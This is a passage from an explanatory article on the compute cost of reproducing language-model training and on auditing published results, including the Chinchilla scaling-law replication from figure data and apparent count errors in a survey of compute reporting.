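| Model | Basis of the estimate | GPU-hours | Cost | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | reported GPUs and time | 221,184 | $719,000 | 25 years |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | reported GPUs and time | 61,440 | $200,000 | 7 years |
| Instella-3B | 6ND at 70% utilisation | 30,851 | $100,000 | 3.5 years |
| MobileLLM-R1-950M | reported GPUs and time, assumed GPU type | 36,864 | $66,000 | 4.2 years |
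| YuLan-Mini-2.4B | 6ND at reported utilisation | 27,073 | $48,000 | 3.1 years |
| Puro-2B | measured GPU-hours | 22,514 | $6,900 | 2.6 years |

The rows are not fully comparable. The 6ND formula at 70 per cent utilisation would put the cost of SmolLM3-3B at only about $258,000, less than the estimate from its reported GPU-hours, which imply a utilisation of about 25 per cent. At that lower utilisation, Instella-3B would cost $280,000 instead of $100,000. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their formula-based estimates are mostly lower bounds. MobileLLM-R1's developers reported using 128 GPUs but not which kind, so Luo and colleagues assumed A100s because an earlier MobileLLM project had used them.

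At the October 2026 price of $2.74 per H100-hour, OLMoE-1B-7B would cost $168,000 to train and SmolLM3-3B would cost $606,000. Each figure covers one successful run and excludes data preparation, failed attempts and salaries. Measuring how much the result depends on the random seed would require more than one run.

Puro-2B is much cheaper to rerun, but the low cost depends partly on the hardware. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so a lab with A100s would have to train in 16-bit arithmetic, which would take about 37,000 GPU-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. The Tsinghua team also modified NVIDIA's software to let gaming cards in different servers exchange data directly, which more than doubled the speed of a common transfer between 24 cards. They say NVIDIA's licence terms prevent them from giving the details in the paper. The training recipe works without this change, but the connection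 between servers is slower.

A group can use much less compute by rerunning only part of the training. For example, Puro-2B's final stretch at a constant learning rate covered 29 billion tokens, which would take about 500 GPU-hours at the run's average speed. Training two versions of that stretch from the same checkpoint, one with a constant rate and one with a falling rate, would take four RTX 5090s about ten days. This requires a checkpoint that includes the optimiser's state as well as the model's weights, and the comparison would test only that part of the recipe.

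### Checking a scaling law from a figure

An audit can find an important error even in an experiment that no university could afford to repeat. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues wanted to check the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to their models. They didn't have the training results, but they had a figure in which each dot's position showed a model's size and training compute, and its colour showed the loss.

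The figure was a vector graphic, which stores each dot as a separate object with exact coordinates and colour. Besiroglu and colleagues converted the PDF into a format that a program could read and extracted these values. They used the axis labels to convert the positions into parameters and FLOP, and the colour bar to convert the colours into losses. The number of training tokens then follows from C = 6ND. Because the colour bar had only 256 shades for losses between 2 and 5, each loss was accurate to about 0.01.

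"Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt" recovered data from 245 of the more than 400 training runs in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" and set aside five with unusually high losses. It then fitted the original formula to the other 240 with the original procedure, which starts from 4,500 combinations of values and keeps the best result. This is a small calculation that doesn't need a GPU. The new curve was closer than the published one to 90 per cent of the points.

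Two errors explained the difference. The first was that the paper rounded the exponent β to 0.28, while a comment in its source file gave 0.2849. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, the rounded exponent makes the data term of the formula 13 per cent too large and adds about 0.04 to the predicted loss. Correcting the rounding closed 87 per cent of the gap in fit between the two curves, measured by log-likelihood.

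The other mistake was in the fitting program. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the result so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. This mistake had a larger practical effect than its share of the gap suggests, because it led to the recommendation of about 70 tokens per parameter instead of 20.

The reported confidence intervals had already suggested a problem, because they were too narrow for the number of runs. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent a, which describes how fast the best model size grows with compute, between 0.454 and 0.455. From 240 recovered runs, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated an 80 per cent interval about 0.046 wide. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval of 0.001 would need about 46² × 240, or roughly 500,000 runs. (Besiroglu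 and colleagues round the ratio up to 50 and get 600,000.) Hoffmann's team had trained fewer than 500 models. The same programming error made the intervals too narrow, because the program barely moved from its starting values each time it recalculated the fit to estimate the uncertainty.

Besiroglu and colleagues could show from the figure that the published fit was wrong, but they learned about the averaging error only after publishing their first version, when one of the original paper's lead authors explained it. They also couldn't tell why the five runs they excluded had such high losses. The models in those runs were trained on fewer tokens relative to their size than almost any others, but the researchers would have needed the training logs or new runs to know whether something had gone wrong.

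An audit of this kind can catch arithmetic mistakes, poor fits, impossible precision and conclusions that don't follow from the data, but not flaws in the training runs themselves. Kaplan's scaling law fitted its data almost perfectly but was still misleading, because the warm-up and other settings had hurt the small models' performance. Porian and colleagues had to train new models to show this.

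Li and colleagues, who surveyed scaling-law papers, also used the recovered data to test how much the result depends on choices in the fitting procedure. They note that such papers often release neither models nor code, which makes full reproduction infeasible.

Hao and colleagues, who surveyed authors about 312 papers, probably reported two counts of papers that lacked compute information as counts of papers that included it. Authors gave a GPU count for 288 of the papers. Hao and colleagues report that human readers found a count in 172 of the PDFs and that GPT-4o mini found one in 116, but 172 is exactly 288 minus 116. They also report that 249 PDFs gave GPU-hours, but 249 is 88.6 per cent of the 281 papers with an author's answer, and 88.6 per cent is the rate they report for missing GPU-hours. If so, only 32 of the 281 papers disclosed their GPU-hours.

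This would also affect the comparison of stated and actual GPU counts. Only 116 papers that used GPUs would have given a number, so the 140 papers compared would have to include the 24 that used other hardware. The share of papers using GPUs that understated the number would then be 65 of 116, or 56 per cent, instead of 46 per cent. As with the scaling law, only the authors can confirm what happened.

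### Small studies and their weaknesses

Many groups can carry out all three kinds of check on a small study. But a group that has barely enough compute for an experiment often runs it only once. Li, for example, trained each stage of L20-Edu-135M once, on one type of card with one set of software.

Other groups can fill this gap with little compute. Five more runs of the main stage with new seeds would take 15 days on one L20 at the original speed, or 12 days at the fastest speed Li measured. By comparison, five reruns of SmolLM3-3B would cost about $3.6 million.

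A reproduced score is harder to compare with the original when the two runs used different GPUs. GPUs differ in the order in which they add long lists of numbers, which changes the rounding. These tiny differences can grow over thousands of updates, so the same code and seed may produce different weights on another GPU. A group that gets a slightly lower score therefore can't tell from one run whether the cause is chance, the hardware or a mistake. Running several seeds on the new GPU would show how much scores vary there and whether the original score falls within that range.

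Researchers can also run more seeds by making each run smaller. The 2,160 baseline training runs in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* took an estimated 260 to 415 GPU-hours, or 7 to 12 minutes each. A lab with one comparable GPU could rerun all of them in 11 to 17 days. But models this small are even less like the ones most people use.

If five groups each repeat a small experiment once on their own hardware, their results show how much the outcome varies across seeds and machines. This works only if the groups publish their results whether or not those results agree with the original. They have little incentive to publish, since reviewers tend to favour papers that seem novel, and a successful repeat produces no new finding.
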